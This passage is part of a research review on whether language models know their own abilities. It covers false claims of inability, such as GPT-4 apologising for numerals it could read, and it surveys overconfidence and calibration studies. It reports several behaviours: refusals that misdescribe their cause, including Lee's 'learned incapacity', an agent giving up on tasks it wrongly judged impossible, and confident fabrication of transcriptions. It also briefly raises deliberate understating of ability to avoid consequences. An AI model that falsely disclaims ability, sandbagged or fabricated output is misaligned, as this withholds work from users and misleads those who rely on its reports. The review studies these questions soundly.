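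Opus 4.8 also did well on a broader test of the same kind of reasoning. In *The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, 2026), jury members of the International Linguistics Olympiad marked its solutions to that year's unseen problems by the rules for human contestants, and it scored the equivalent of a gold medal. None of those problems concerned numbers. Nobody appears to have repeated the test of digit scripts on 2026 models, so the figures for Thai and Burmese may also be out of date. If Opus 4.8 repeated a modest statement that was accurate for Sonnet 4.5, it could be denying an ability it has.

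### Confident misreadings of a page from 1516

When language models misjudge their ability to read writing in an image, they often overstate it. In April 2025, the computer scientist Ernest Davis showed ChatGPT, running the model o4-mini-high, photographs of a psalter (a book of psalms) printed in Genoa in 1516. Its pages set out the psalms in parallel columns of Hebrew, Greek, Arabic, Aramaic and Latin, with a commentary in Latin (Davis, 2025, *The Bot and the Psalter*).

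The model did some of this impressively. It recognised the psalms and read a Latin translation that does not seem to be available online, correctly expanding many of the printer's abbreviations. But it counted four columns in one session and five in another, when there were eight. It also identified the ornamental letter at the head of the Hebrew text as *bet*, and repeated this when Davis asked again. It then quoted the psalm, which begins with *aleph*, and named *aleph* as the first letter without mentioning its earlier answer.

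The model also overlooked a column of handwritten notes in Greek letters. When Davis pointed out something to the left of the Hebrew, the model described it as tiny Hebrew notes of the kind scribes traditionally added to the Bible. It also presented an Arabic version of the first verse as the text on the page, but the page has a different translation. Davis concludes that many of the answers came from preconceptions about such books instead of the image.

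Davis prints no reply in which the model said it could not make something out. An accurate reply would have been "I recognise this book and know the psalm, but I can't reliably read individual letters or count the columns in this photograph." Three conversations with one model can't show how common such errors are, and a crowded sixteenth-century page is a hard test. The mistakes about columns and letters are still informative, because Davis could check them against the page.

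Larger tests have found that a model can answer in the right script without reading the text correctly. In *GlotOCR Bench* (2026), which measures how well models transcribe images of text in many scripts, GPT-4.1 answered in Telugu script for all 100 Telugu images, but only 20% of its transcriptions were accurate. For Georgian, it used the right script 96% of the time and was accurate 8% of the time. A user who knew neither script would not have noticed the errors. The tests in *KhatianDoc* included symbols that were probably absent from the models' training data, and each family of models tended to replace them with a particular familiar character.

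Even a model's stated confidence may give no warning of an error. Source Library, a project that uses AI to transcribe early printed books, tried Google's Gemini 3 Flash on four ancient cuneiform tablets. The model correctly identified a law from the Code of Hammurabi, but it also invented an entire Sumerian document and gave its confidence as 0.95. The project reported this informal trial on its own blog, and the result is little guide to how often the model makes such errors.

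## Why would a model say it cannot do something it can do?

GPT-4's apologies have several possible causes, and more than one may have contributed. Any explanation has to account for why GPT-4 apologized for some pairs of Thai or Burmese numbers and not others, and more often with some multiplication signs.

### Refusals learned from examples

Post-training teaches a model to refuse partly by training it on examples of refusals. Each example pairs a request with a reply, and training makes the model more likely to give similar requests that reply. If the reply is "I cannot do this", the model becomes more likely to write that sentence, whether or not it can do the task. Training doesn't check the claim against the model's actual performance unless the developer adds a test for it.

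In *Cannot or Should Not?*, von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) labelled 8,650 refusals from public collections of training examples and chat logs. More than half came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of conversations between members of the public and various chatbots. They separated refusals in which the model *should not* comply, for example because the request is illegal, from those in which it says it *cannot*. Their taxonomy divides the cannot-refusals into five broad types.

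| Type of cannot-refusal | What is missing | Sample request and reply |
|---|---|---|
| Modality | A channel such as images or sound | Draw a cat: a text model cannot draw pictures |
| Skill | The ability to do the task | Multiply 987654 by 123456: it cannot do such large multiplications accurately, so the user should try a calculator |
| Missing information | A fact, or context from the user | Who won the 2025 World Series: its last update was in 2023 |
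| Missing identity | Preferences and opinions | What is your favourite colour: an AI has none |
| Invalid premise | A question that makes sense | Who is the Pope of Maxvorstadt: there is no such person |

GPT-4's apology could belong to either of the first two types, depending on whether a numeral system counts as a kind of input or as something to work out. Its reply that a string of Roman numerals joined by an x was not a valid number belongs under "invalid premise".

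The labels record why a model refused, but the project did not test whether those reasons were true. The definition of the skill category assumes they are, since it says the model refuses a calculation "because it knows it does not have the necessary mathematical capabilities". But the sample refusal about large multiplications is accurate only for some models. A model that must write the product at once will probably get it wrong, while one that can write out its working or use a calculator may get it right. A developer who trains both models on this example teaches the second to make a false claim of inability.

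The examples may also fail to show clearly when a refusal applies. Four people independently labelled 501 of the refusals, and all four agreed on a single category for only 27% of them. The researchers had chosen this sample to include unusual cases, so agreement on ordinary refusals would probably be higher. But they also attribute the disagreement to the many replies that gave no clear reason. If people can't tell from a refusal what the obstacle was, a model trained on it may well learn a superficial cue instead, such as the presence of strange symbols.

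If GPT-4 learned its apology this way, the apology should appear only after post-training. The little evidence available is consistent with this, since Edwards reports no apologies from the base model.

The form of the apology also looks like a product of training. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals of harmful requests, while those released by early 2026 did so in 0–4%. The requests were of the same kind, so whether a model apologises depends more on how its developer trained it than on the request.

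Learned refusals can explain where GPT-4 got the sentence saying it could not read the numerals, but not why it used that sentence for one pair of Burmese numbers and not for the next.

### Descriptions of older or weaker systems

A model also learns about chatbots from what people have written about them and from what earlier chatbots wrote about themselves. These statements go out of date, so a model that repeats them may be wrong about itself. For example, "A text model cannot draw pictures" was true of the first version of ChatGPT but is false of a chatbot that can use an image generator.

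Such statements can easily enter post-training data. Von Recum and colleagues note that the replies in training examples usually come from human annotators or language models. Some of the refusals they collected came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users had made public. A developer who trains a new model on an older model's replies also copies the older model's statements about its limits.

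This shows that outdated self-descriptions could spread, but not that they cause false claims of inability. To test that directly, researchers could train two models that differ only in whether their training data includes descriptions of weaker systems, then compare how often each falsely denies an ability. Nobody appears to have published such a test, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

This explanation only partly fits the numeral case. Even if GPT-4 never read that chatbots fail on Burmese digits in particular, it may have picked up the common assumption that software handles rare languages badly. But a belief that general should make GPT-4 apologize whenever the script appears, and changing an asterisk to a dot should make no difference.

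### A default response that recognition suppresses

Some models have internal signals that help determine whether they answer or decline. The most detailed account is *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model released in October 2024. The researchers broke the model's internal activity into "features", patterns that often correspond to a recognisable concept such as Texas or rhyming. They then traced which features strengthen or weaken others, and checked the result by changing features and observing the effect on the reply.

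One prompt asked Claude which sport Michael Batkin plays, though the model had no information about anyone called that. Claude apologised and said it could not find a record of a sports figure with that name. Without the formatting that marks a conversation, the same model completed the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". It had the same information in both cases, so the difference came from its role as an assistant.

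In a conversation, Claude seems to refuse by default. Features active in any exchange between a user and the assistant also activate a group of "can't answer" features, which make an apology more likely. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen that group. When the question is which sport Michael Jordan plays, features connected with Jordan activate others that represent a known person or a known answer. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model replies "Basketball".

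When the researchers strengthened Claude's "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, it stopped apologising and named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they weakened the same features during the question about Jordan, it sometimes replied with a word that suggested uncertainty, such as "Hypothetical".

Strengthening the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and most effects required changes much larger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. They also report that their method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

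Smaller models have something similar. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues asked Google's Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024). They counted something as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They found one signal that was active almost only for known things and another almost only for unknown ones. "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men" activated the first signal, and "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men" activated the second.

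These signals affect whether the model refuses. On 100 questions about unknown things, strengthening the "unknown" signal made the smaller version of Gemma 2 refuse nearly every time, and removing it made refusals much rarer. The effects were weaker in the larger version and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Ferrando and colleagues found the signals using the base model, but the same signals controlled refusals in the chat model, so they suggest that post-training reused an existing mechanism. Gemma 2's developers had deliberately included examples that encourage refusals.

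Researchers could also make the model refuse a question about a famous basketball player, whom it normally recognised, by strengthening the "unknown" signal. This refusal may have been accurate rather than a false claim of inability. The signal also makes later parts of the model, which retrieve the facts, attend less to the player's name, so the altered model may have been unable to recall them.

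The signals had much less influence on what Gemma 2 said about its own knowledge. When the researchers asked "Are you sure you know" a particular player or film, the model leaned towards "yes" even for ones it did not know, and changing the signals shifted the answer only slightly. Different causes may therefore determine whether a model declines a question and how it answers questions about its abilities.

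### How a rare script could leave the default in place

None of this research examined numerals, and outsiders cannot inspect GPT-4 in the same way, so the following explanation of GPT-4's apologies is an inference.

Suppose that GPT-4's default response is also an apology, which strong signals of familiarity suppress. Problems like 373x323 in Hindu-Arabic digits are common in the training data, so they produce strong signals and the apology is suppressed. When the same problem is written in Burmese digits, each number is a string of tokens that seldom occurred in training, so the signals are weak and the apology remains likely. The parts of the model that convert digits and multiply may still work, because they need not depend on those signals. GPT-4 could therefore say it cannot read a number even while it is converting the digits correctly.

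Lindsey and colleagues found the opposite error in Claude. They asked it to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named a famous paper that he did not write. The "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognised his name, and they held back the apology even though the model did not know the answer. In the numeral case, a model that could read the symbols but did not recognise them would wrongly say it could not read them. The newer models converted Balinese digits, which hardly occur in training text, so a model can read symbols it has rarely seen.

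The inference fits several facts. The apologies occurred with the two scripts that Edwards thought GPT-4 had seen least, and in response to prompts that contained only a sum. They seem to have stopped when the prompt included instructions in words and an example of the answer, which would have made the task more familiar.

The smaller problems are harder to explain. The digits in the one- and two-digit multiplications were just as rare, so GPT-4 should have apologized for these too if the unfamiliar script were the only cause, but *Language and Capabilities* mentions no such apologies. The inference holds only if the relevant signal reflects how familiar the whole problem is, including the multiplication. Small problems would then seem more familiar, since GPT-4 had evidently learned small products well and three-digit products only partly. This explanation is possible, but no experiment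 supports it.

Ferrando and colleagues also warn that what they found may be specific to recalling facts. A model that can detect whether it has stored information about a player may have no comparable signal for whether it can carry out a procedure, such as reading a number.

### Close calls between an answer and an apology

At temperature 0, a tiny difference between the scores of two tokens can decide the whole reply. For example, if GPT-4 gave the first word of an apology a 41% chance of coming next and the first word of an answer 40%, it would apologise every time. A different digit or multiplication sign in the prompt could raise the 40% to 42%, and GPT-4 would then answer instead.

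*Language and Capabilities* gives some evidence that GPT-4's replies were this finely balanced. The four English wordings gave nearly the same accuracy, but GPT-4 got about 8–10% of the problems it solved under one wording wrong under at least one of the others. Edwards also looked at the base model's scores for the first token of an answer and found that wrong tokens close to the right one often had competitive scores.

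Edwards's general impression was that base models become less consistent the less training they have had in an area and the less context the prompt gives them. The base model solved a problem posed in Nepali but replied to one in Burmese with what *Language and Capabilities* calls "strange non-sequiturs". A sum in Burmese digits with no surrounding text combines a rare language with little context.

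Once a reply begins with "I apologize, but I am unable to", the most likely continuation is something the model might plausibly be unable to do. When the prompt consists entirely of Burmese digits, reading them is an obvious candidate. The stated reason would then come after the choice to refuse and need not describe its cause. Lindsey and colleagues make a similar point about the Karpathy paper example, where they say it made sense for the model to produce a plausible guess once it had committed to answering.

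The opening of a model's response does not completely determine the rest. In one published exchange, Claude began to answer a disguised request for bomb-making instructions, then refused in the next sentence. GPT-4 could likewise have apologised and then given the product, but Edwards describes it apologising at length for being unable to give any answer.

If the first few words matter this much, making GPT-4 begin its reply differently should turn some apologies into answers. The later experiments came close to testing this because they fixed the format of the replies. However, their prompts also added an explanation of the task, which may have caused the improvement instead.

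The best explanation for why GPT-4's response varied from one pair of numbers to the next is that apologising and answering were about equally likely, so small differences between the pairs could change the result. This doesn't explain why an apology was so likely in the first place. GPT-4 must already have had some tendency to apologise, whether from examples of refusals, outdated descriptions of language models or an internal default.

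### Rules presented as inability

A chatbot may also decline a request because its training discourages the topic, but say that it is unable to help. Lee (2025), in *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models*, calls this "learned incapacity". (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the part of post-training that uses people's ratings.) The name alludes to learned helplessness, the psychological term for giving up after repeatedly experiencing events one cannot control.

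Lee's evidence is an 86-turn conversation in Korean with an unnamed commercial chatbot. The chatbot discussed the prospects of an AI recruitment company in South Korea in detail, covering regulation, established competitors and possible business models. But when Lee asked it to judge its own provider critically, it replied that it could not do so without access to internal documents. It presumably had no internal documents from the other companies either, so the lack of them doesn't explain the difference well.

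The study can show that such a pattern is possible, but not how common it is or what causes it. Lee held the conversation, chose it because it displayed the pattern, and classified the replies. Lee deliberately asked confrontational questions and repeatedly pointed out contradictions. The chatbot eventually agreed that its behaviour was "an obvious inconsistency", but this is weak evidence because chatbots often give way to a persistent user. The tasks also differed in more than their subject, since one involved assessing a start-up's chances and the other judging a provider's motives. Lee does not claim to have found a cause or that the pattern holds for other models.

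A much larger study suggests that models rarely disguise a refusal as inability when a request is harmful. Li and colleagues gave 200 harmful requests to 16 models and used GPT-5.5 to sort the refusals by the reason given. The models cited ethics or harm in about 70% of refusals, gave no reason in 23%, cited their rules in 6%, and claimed inability in only 1%. GPT-5.5 agreed with human labels on the reason in 72 of 77 test cases. The requests did not include questions about a model's own provider, so the study doesn't contradict Lee.

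Refusals that give no reason may mislead more people than the 1% that claim inability. GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals. A user who reads only "I can't assist with that" has to guess whether the model is not allowed to help or not able to.

A hidden rule is unlikely to have caused GPT-4's apologies about numerals. Multiplying two numbers written in Thai digits is harmless, and a rule against it should have applied to every pair, but GPT-4 multiplied some of them.

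A model could also understate its ability deliberately, for example to avoid the consequences of a high test score, but nothing in the numeral case suggests that GPT-4 did so.

### What would identify the cause

No study has identified why GPT-4 apologized. The most plausible account combines several of these explanations: post-training taught the model to apologize, unfamiliar digits kept an apology likely, and small details of the prompt determined whether it gave one. But this account draws on experiments with other models and tasks, and it was devised after the apologies were observed.

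The role of close calls would be the easiest part to check. A researcher could give a model many arithmetic problems in Thai and Burmese digits and record the scores of the first few candidate tokens for each reply. If close calls are responsible, an apology and an answer should have similar scores in most of the problems where the model apologises. The researcher could then start the replies to those problems with "The product of", without changing the prompt, and count the correct answers.

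Testing the internal default requires a model whose internals researchers can inspect, such as Gemma or Llama, and that makes false apologies about numerals. If weakening its "can't answer" or "unknown" signals led it to give correct products instead of apologies, that would be strong evidence that the default had been blocking an ability. If it gave wrong products, the apology would have been more accurate. Even a clear result would apply to GPT-4 only by analogy. To find out whether GPT-4 learned the sentence from particular examples, researchers would have to search its training data, which OpenAI has not published.

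## How well do models predict which tasks they will solve?

When researchers ask language models how likely they are to complete a task, the models' estimates are usually too high. GPT-4 made the opposite error in its apologies, which understated what it could do. The same model can make both errors, but the usual measures of forecasting don't show how often it underestimates itself.

### Two ways to score a forecast

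A model's in-advance confidence is the probability of success it gives before it tries a task. Researchers collect these forecasts for many tasks, have the model attempt them all, and compare the forecasts with the results.

Overconfidence is the average forecast minus the share of tasks the model solves. If pᵢ is the forecast for task i, and yᵢ is 1 when the model solves the task and 0 when it fails, then over N tasks:

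overconfidence = (1/N) Σ pᵢ − (1/N) Σ yᵢ

A negative result means that the model is underconfident.

Discriminatory power is a model's ability to give higher forecasts to the tasks it will solve than to those it will fail. The usual measure is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". If someone picks one solved task and one failed task at random, the AUROC is the chance that the solved task had the higher forecast, with a tie counting as half:

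AUROC = P(p_solved > p_failed) + ½ P(p_solved = p_failed)

A perfect forecaster scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. Here is an invented example with five tasks:

| Task | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | Solved |
| B | 80% | Failed |
| C | 70% | Solved |
| D | 60% | Failed |
| E | 50% | Failed |

The average forecast was 70% and the model solved 40% of the tasks, so it was overconfident by 30 percentage points. The solved task had the higher forecast in five of the six possible pairs of a solved task and a failed one, all except C with B, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

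A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If this model lowered every forecast by 30 points, its overconfidence would disappear and its AUROC would stay the same. If it forecast 40% for every task, it would also not be overconfident, but its AUROC would be 0.5 and its forecasts would not help in choosing between tasks.

### Forecasts for 1,140 coding problems

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) ran three experiments on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The first used 1,140 short Python problems from the BigCodeBench benchmark. The researchers told the model not to solve the problem, warned that failing it later would be a very costly mistake, and asked for the likelihood of success as a percentage. The model attempted the problem separately.

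The researchers turned off the hidden chain of thought in models that had one. Otherwise a model could have solved the problem first and based its stated confidence on that attempt, rather than predicting whether it would succeed.

Every model overestimated its success rate, despite the warning. Most did better than chance at predicting which problems they would solve (AUROC above 0.5).

More capable models were not reliably better at predicting which tasks they would solve. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as general capability rose, and the AUROC seemed to improve. The GPT and Llama models showed no such trend. Most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several of the GPT and Llama models.

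### Contracts that pay a dollar or cost a dollar

The second experiment tested whether models learn from failure. Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine contracts in a row, each for one BigCodeBench problem. For every contract, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code and earned $1 if the code was correct or lost $1 if it was not. The earlier contracts and their results stayed in the prompt, and the instructions told the model to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

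To make half of the contracts solvable, the researchers collected 271 problems that all the models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. They then used all 2⁹ = 512 possible sequences of nine solvable or unsolvable contracts. (GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out later and received slightly altered sets.) A model that accepted every contract, or declined every one, would break even on average. One that predicted perfectly would earn an average of 50 cents per contract.

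By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had learned to accept only about half of the offers, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts or its acceptance rate, and its profit stayed close to zero. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 improved their profits most. More capable models tended to learn better, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model.

The successful models mainly became more cautious, accepting fewer contracts. Their AUROC rose only slightly, so they had become little better at telling solvable problems from unsolvable ones. Their average predicted chance of success also stayed above 50%, although they could solve only half of the problems.

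A model that has some ability to tell which contracts it can solve may raise its profit just by accepting fewer of them, without getting better at ranking them. Suppose it receives 100 contracts, of which 50 are solvable, and it gains $1 for each success and loses $1 for each failure. If it accepts them all, it breaks even. If it accepts only the 50 with the highest forecasts, and 35 of those are solvable, it gains $35 and loses $15, for a profit of $20.

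In that example, the model also declines 15 contracts that it could have fulfilled. It gets no feedback on them, and models in the experiment got none on the contracts they declined. Their experience could therefore correct overclaims but not false claims of inability.

The models' decisions mostly followed their forecasts. For each model, Barkan and colleagues looked for a forecast threshold above which the model accepted contracts and below which it declined them, and they let the threshold vary with the money the model had made so far. These thresholds correctly predicted nearly all of the decisions.

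A threshold also shows how a model weighs gains against losses. At the threshold p, accepting and declining should be equally attractive, so if u(w) is the value that the model's choices imply for having w dollars:

p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

Suppose a model with no profit or loss so far has a threshold of 70%. If we set u(0) to 0 and u(1) to 1, the equation becomes 0.7 + 0.3 × u(−1) = 0, so u(−1) is about −2.3. For this model, losing a dollar matters more than twice as much as gaining one. All the models were risk-averse in this sense, which is why a small drop in their forecasts could lead them to decline many more contracts. Their choices were reasonable given their forecasts, but the forecasts were too high.

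### Forecasts during a task

The third experiment tested whether a model forecasts better once it has started work. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which a model has to fix a reported problem in an existing codebase, though a technical fault ruled out one task. The model could make up to 70 tool calls, each of which ran a command or some Python code, and after every call it estimated its chance of solving the task.

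Barkan and colleagues found that the extra information did not help most of the ten models. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten at the tasks, became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models' AUROC rose at first because their confidence grew quickly on tasks they would go on to solve, then fell below its starting point as they slowly became confident about the other tasks too. Reasoning models did no better than the rest, and sometimes did worse.

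A later study found that confidence can also fall during a task without becoming more informative. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind. A separate copy of the same model read the work in progress and estimated the chance of success. For Claude, the average estimate was 58% a quarter of the way through and 17% three quarters of the way through. Claude solved 27% of the tasks, so the later estimates were too low on average, and they had fallen about as much for the tasks it solved as for those it failed.

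The two studies may have different findings about Claude because they used different models, tasks and methods. In the earlier study, the model doing the work also judged its own progress, while in the later one a fresh copy of the model judged that progress.

When the copies reviewed finished work, they were again too optimistic. The average estimate was 73% for GPT, which had solved 35% of the tasks, and 77% for Gemini, which had solved 22%. Estimates made before work began had a slightly higher AUROC than these reviews for all three models, but the differences were not statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution reassures the reviewer and draws attention away from the difficulty of the task.

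### Have newer models improved?

Overconfidence has persisted in 2026, though stronger models sometimes show less of it. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared two small models, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, with GLM-5.2, a leading open-weight model, on two sets of tasks that involve typing commands into a computer. GLM-5.2 was overconfident by 13 points on the easier set and 15 on the harder one. The small models were overconfident by 22 to 41 points.

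Two of the tasks show how much the forecasts can vary in accuracy. On one, Qwen3.5-9B forecast an 18% chance of success and succeeded in one of 32 attempts, while GLM-5.2 forecast 96% and succeeded in 29. On the other, both models forecast 88%, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

The most demanding test so far is *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), in which Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open mathematical conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least an even chance of settling. They removed 13 because others had already solved them or the statements were faulty. The model estimated its chance of solving each of the remaining 87 at 62% on average, and it solved nine (10%).

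The model solved nine open problems, which is impressive, but its forecasts were very poor as probabilities. By average squared error, a common measure, it would have done better to answer 50% every time. Its AUROC was 0.71, though, so the forecasts were useful for deciding which problems to try first. It solved four of the 17 problems with forecasts of at least 75%, and five of the other 70.

Part of the overconfidence may come from how the model chose the problems. A forecaster that picks tasks because they look promising will tend to pick ones where it has overestimated its chance of success. The list also left out every problem the model thought it had less than a 50% chance of solving, so this study could not have detected cases where the model wrongly said it couldn't solve a problem.

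### Too low on easy tasks, too high on hard ones

Many of the largest gaps come from tests that the models mostly fail. On easy tasks, models can underestimate themselves instead. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, gave GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B multiple-choice science questions at high school, college and expert level. The models received the questions in groups of ten and estimated how many they could answer, then answered them in response to a separate prompt. They tended to underestimate their scores on easy groups and overestimate them on hard ones.

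People make the same mistake, but the models' estimates varied even less with difficulty than people's do. The models gave higher estimates when the prompt told them to play an expert and lower ones when it told them to play a layman, although their accuracy hardly changed.

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern in 11 models on six sets of questions. The models stated their confidence in answers they were giving or judging, rather than predicting in advance whether they would succeed. They were overconfident overall, with average confidence of 88% and average accuracy of 79%, but nearly all of them were underconfident on a set of science questions and on a reading test.

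To vary the difficulty without changing the kind of question, the researchers had the models guess the age at which a person would die, given their sex and an age they had already reached. The models also stated the probability that the guess would be within a certain number of years of the truth. Official life tables give the real probability.

| Margin allowed | Average stated confidence | Actual probability |
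|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

The actual probability of success rose by 82 points from the hardest questions to the easiest, but the stated confidence rose by only 46. A forecaster whose estimates vary too little with difficulty will be overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones, even if it is not optimistic or pessimistic in general. As an extreme example, if a model always forecasts 70%, its forecast is 50 points too high on tasks it solves 20% of the time and 25 points too low on tasks it solves 95% of the time.

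The reasoning models did much better on this test, with an average correlation of 0.94 between their stated confidence and the actual probability, compared with 0.48 for the other models. Reasoning did not help in the coding experiments, perhaps because a model can't work out whether it will fix a bug in the way it can work out a life expectancy.

The underconfidence in the easy–hard pattern is too mild to explain GPT-4's apologies, even though reading Thai digits was easy for it. Someone who says 80% when the truth is 92% is still predicting success, whereas GPT-4 said it could not do the task.

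### Questions that models expected to fail

In *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025) found clearer examples of models understating what they can do. They asked each model to write a multiple-choice question that it would probably get wrong, give the correct answer, and explain why it would fail. Nearly all the models wrote factual questions that they could answer.

Three models wrote questions they thought they might get wrong, but they answered them correctly when researchers tested them. A small Llama model wrote a question about the capital of France and explained that it might choose Berlin. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote one about the exact value of the gravitational constant and said that recalling so many digits would be hard. Gemini 2.5 Pro's question was which of several so-called berries is not botanically a berry, and it explained that its training data mostly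 used the word in the everyday sense.

The explanations sound like things people say about language models, and Gemini's would be a reasonable account of a real mistake. They were still false claims of inability, or close to it, since the models predicted failures that did not happen. But the request encouraged this. The models had to supply the correct answer, which made it hard to choose a fact they didn't know, and they had no option to reply that they could think of no such question. Ezra and colleagues point out that there were better solutions, such as asking when the model wrote the question, but no model found one. They report this as an additional experiment and give no counts.

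In the main benchmark's ranking test, each of 15 models saw four exam questions with their answers and ranked the questions by how hard it would find them. The score was the share of question pairs in the right order, so guessing would give 50%. The larger models scored around 70% and the smaller ones around 60%. Reasoning models answered more of the questions correctly than comparable models without reasoning (88% against 80%), but ranked them no better.

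These scores partly measure how well a model predicts the length of its own answers, rather than its ability. If a model answered two questions correctly, the benchmark treated the one with the longer answer as harder. The better models got most questions right, so these length comparisons determined much of their score.

In another test, models predicted whether they would answer or decline each of about 1,000 requests, some harmless and some not. For nearly all the models, most of the wrong predictions were that they would decline requests they then answered. The test measured willingness rather than ability, and the models themselves judged whether their replies counted as answers. But it shows that models that overestimate their success on hard tasks can also wrongly predict that they will give no answer.

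### How an overconfident model can deny abilities it has

Both errors can occur together. Suppose a model states whether it can do each of 100 tasks and then tries them all.

| Statement | Solved | Failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I can do this" | 55 | 25 | 80 |
| "I cannot do this" | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Out of 100 tasks, the model predicts that it will solve 80 and actually solves 70, so it is overconfident by 10 percentage points overall. Yet it solves 15 of the 20 tasks it predicted it would fail, so three quarters of its predictions of failure are wrong.

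For yes-or-no predictions like these, overconfidence is the number of overclaims minus the number of false claims of inability, divided by the number of tasks. Here it is (25 − 15)/100, or 0.10. Because the two kinds of error offset each other, a positive score shows only that overclaims are more common. A model with 10 overclaims and no false claims of inability on the same 100 tasks would also score 0.10.

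A good AUROC does not rule out false claims of inability either. In the table, the AUROC is about 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, because the model does better on the tasks it says it can't do. Suppose instead that it solves 62 of the 80 tasks it says it can do and 8 of the 20 it says it can't. It is still overconfident by 10 points, but its AUROC rises to 0.64, matching the best in-advance result that Kaddour and colleagues measured. Even so, 40% of its claims of inability are false.

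Real data can show both errors too. Across all their models and methods, Kaddour and colleagues found that 62% of the estimates for failed tasks put the chance of success at 70% or more, while 11% of the estimates for solved tasks put it below 30%. The 11% is a share of the solved tasks, so it doesn't measure how often a model is wrong when it says "I cannot do this", which is what someone reading that answer needs to know.

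### Why a forecast is not an apology

GPT-4's apologies also differed in kind from the self-reports in these experiments. For every task, the researcher asks the model to forecast its chance of success, from 0 to 100%. GPT-4 apologised although nobody had asked whether it could read the numerals. Even if it had forecast a 90% chance of success for every multiplication, it might still have apologised for some of them.

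Models seldom volunteer that they can't do a task. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) tested this with number puzzles. Error rates rose steeply as the puzzles became harder, but with an ordinary prompt only DeepSeek-V3.2 spontaneously expressed any self-doubt, and it did so in fewer than 1% of cases. The rate may be very different for unfamiliar scripts. If unfamiliar symbols prompt models to say they can't do a task and difficulty doesn't, a model could give no warning on puzzles it can't solve and still say it can't read numerals that it can.

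The probability a model states may also have little influence on whether it declines to answer. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, gave models one point for a correct answer, took away λ points for a wrong one, and gave nothing for declining. A model with confidence c gains on average by answering only if c is at least λ/(1 + λ). With a penalty of 10 points, it should decline unless it is at least 91% confident.

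The models kept answering almost every question, even with penalties of up to 100 points. On a very difficult exam, GPT-5 mini's average stated confidence was 67%. When the penalty was 10 points or more, its decisions about whether to answer were consistent with its own confidence only 26% of the time.

In the contracts experiment, by contrast, the models' decisions closely followed their forecasts. The stakes may explain much of the difference. A contract that pays $1 or costs $1 corresponds to a penalty of one point, and Wang and colleagues found mostly consistent decisions when penalties were low. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), four models' stated confidence also helped predict which questions they would later decline, even after accounting for the probabilities they assigned to the possible answers.

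The wording of the question also matters. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) compared several kinds of self-assessment from 12 models on 38 tasks. Models' ratings of their ability, or of the effort a task would take, predicted correct answers better than their stated confidence did. Ferrando and colleagues found something similar in Gemma 2, where the internal signals that controlled refusals had little effect on the model's answers about whether it knew something.

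A model can also decide that a task is impossible after a failed attempt, regardless of what it would have predicted beforehand. *Skeptic* (Sun, Deng and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3.8-27B as it wrote and revised programs to control a simulated robot. In one case, the robot's gripper missed a drawer handle and closed on air. The model concluded that the drawer was mechanically blocked, and gave up on a second task with the same drawer for that reason. On average, it wrongly judged 19.5 of 60 tasks to be impossible. Although these judgments were about the tasks rather than the model's own skill, they had the same effect as "I cannot do this", because the model stopped trying while it still had attempts left.

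Calibration studies can miss doubt expressed in words. Michael and colleagues left out 54 replies in which a model hedged with phrases such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure", because their plan had no rule for scoring them. That was reasonable for a study of numbers, but those replies were the closest thing in the data to a spontaneous statement of doubt.

A researcher could compare the two kinds of self-report directly by giving one model the same sums in Thai and Burmese digits under two conditions. In one, the model would state its chance of success before each sum. In the other, it would receive only the sum, and the researcher would count how often it apologised. If the model apologised for sums it had given itself a high chance of solving, its forecasts would be a poor guide to when it apologises.

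## Does a model know more about itself than an outsider does?

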